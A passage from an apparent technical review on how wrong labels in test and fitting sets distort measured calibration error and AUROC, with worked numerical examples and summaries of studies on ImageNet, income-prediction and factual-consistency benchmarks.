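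Their method is circular in the same way as automatic cleaning. If the model is confidently wrong and the label is right, the method discounts the label and leaves the model overconfident. It worked well when errors were random, with an ECE of 0.080 compared with 0.151 for the standard adjustment. When annotators missed positive cases more often than they mislabeled negative ones, it did no better than the standard adjustment (0.146 against 0.144). With 40% of labels wrong, it was slightly worse than making no adjustment.

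### Wrong labels in the test set

Suppose a model is right 95% of the time and gives every answer 95% confidence, so it is perfectly calibrated. Suppose also that 5% of the test labels are wrong. If there are many classes, the model will almost never match a wrong label, so it will agree with the labels in only about 90% of cases (0.95 × 0.95). The test therefore makes it look almost 5 points overconfident. A developer who trusted the result would lower the model's confidence and make it underconfident.

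Wrong test labels can distort discrimination even more. Suppose another model gives 2,000 answers, 1,900 of them right, and has one confidence level for all the right answers and a lower one for all the wrong ones. Its true AUROC is 1. With 5% wrong labels, the test marks 95 right answers as mistakes, alongside the 100 real ones. Those 95 have the same confidence as the answers marked right, so comparisons between them are ties, which count as half. The measured AUROC is therefore (95 × 0.5 + 100 × 1)/195, or 0.76. If only half the model's answers had been right, the same label error rate would have lowered its AUROC only to 0.98. The more accurate a model is, the larger the share of its apparent mistakes that are label errors, so this problem grows as models improve.

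*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) examined ten widely used datasets and found many wrong labels, although correcting them did not change how the models ranked. Adebayo and colleagues later flipped test labels, without changing the model, to see how label errors affect measured calibration. In one income-prediction task, flipping 10% of the labels changed the measured calibration error by at least 20%. On every dataset, the smallest demographic group was affected most. A fairness audit could therefore report a difference in calibration between groups that comes largely from errors in the audit's own labels.

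Nahum and colleagues found label error rates of 6–21% in samples from four factual-consistency datasets, and correcting the labels changed how the models ranked. GPT-4's AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.93. One classifier trained on the original labels fell from 0.84 to 0.80, and from second place to eighth out of nine. It had apparently learned some of the dataset's mistakes, which were scored as correct answers before the labels were fixed.

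Calibration results can look better than they should when the labels used for fitting and testing share errors, as can happen when developers test a model with the flawed check that trained it. Hao and colleagues lowered a network's expected calibration error on ImageNet from 0.262 to 0.030, but they fitted and tested the adjustment on two halves of the same flawed label set. The lower figure therefore partly measures how well the network's confidence predicts ImageNet's labels, including the wrong ones.

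Cleaning a test set can introduce its own bias. After Hao and colleagues cleaned ImageNet, the accuracy of two combined models rose from 90.1% to 96.3%. They used different models for cleaning and testing, but strong image models often make similar mistakes. About a third of the images that only their method flagged did not have clear label errors. Some of the improvement may therefore come from removing images that the tested models actually got wrong.

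Rechecking by experts reduces this problem but does not eliminate it if the experts see only the disputed labels. Nahum and colleagues' experts reviewed only the examples where the language models disagreed with the original label. If the models agreed with a wrong label, it stayed in the test and they were still marked right. To find such errors, people would also have to check a random sample of the answers that the test marks as right.
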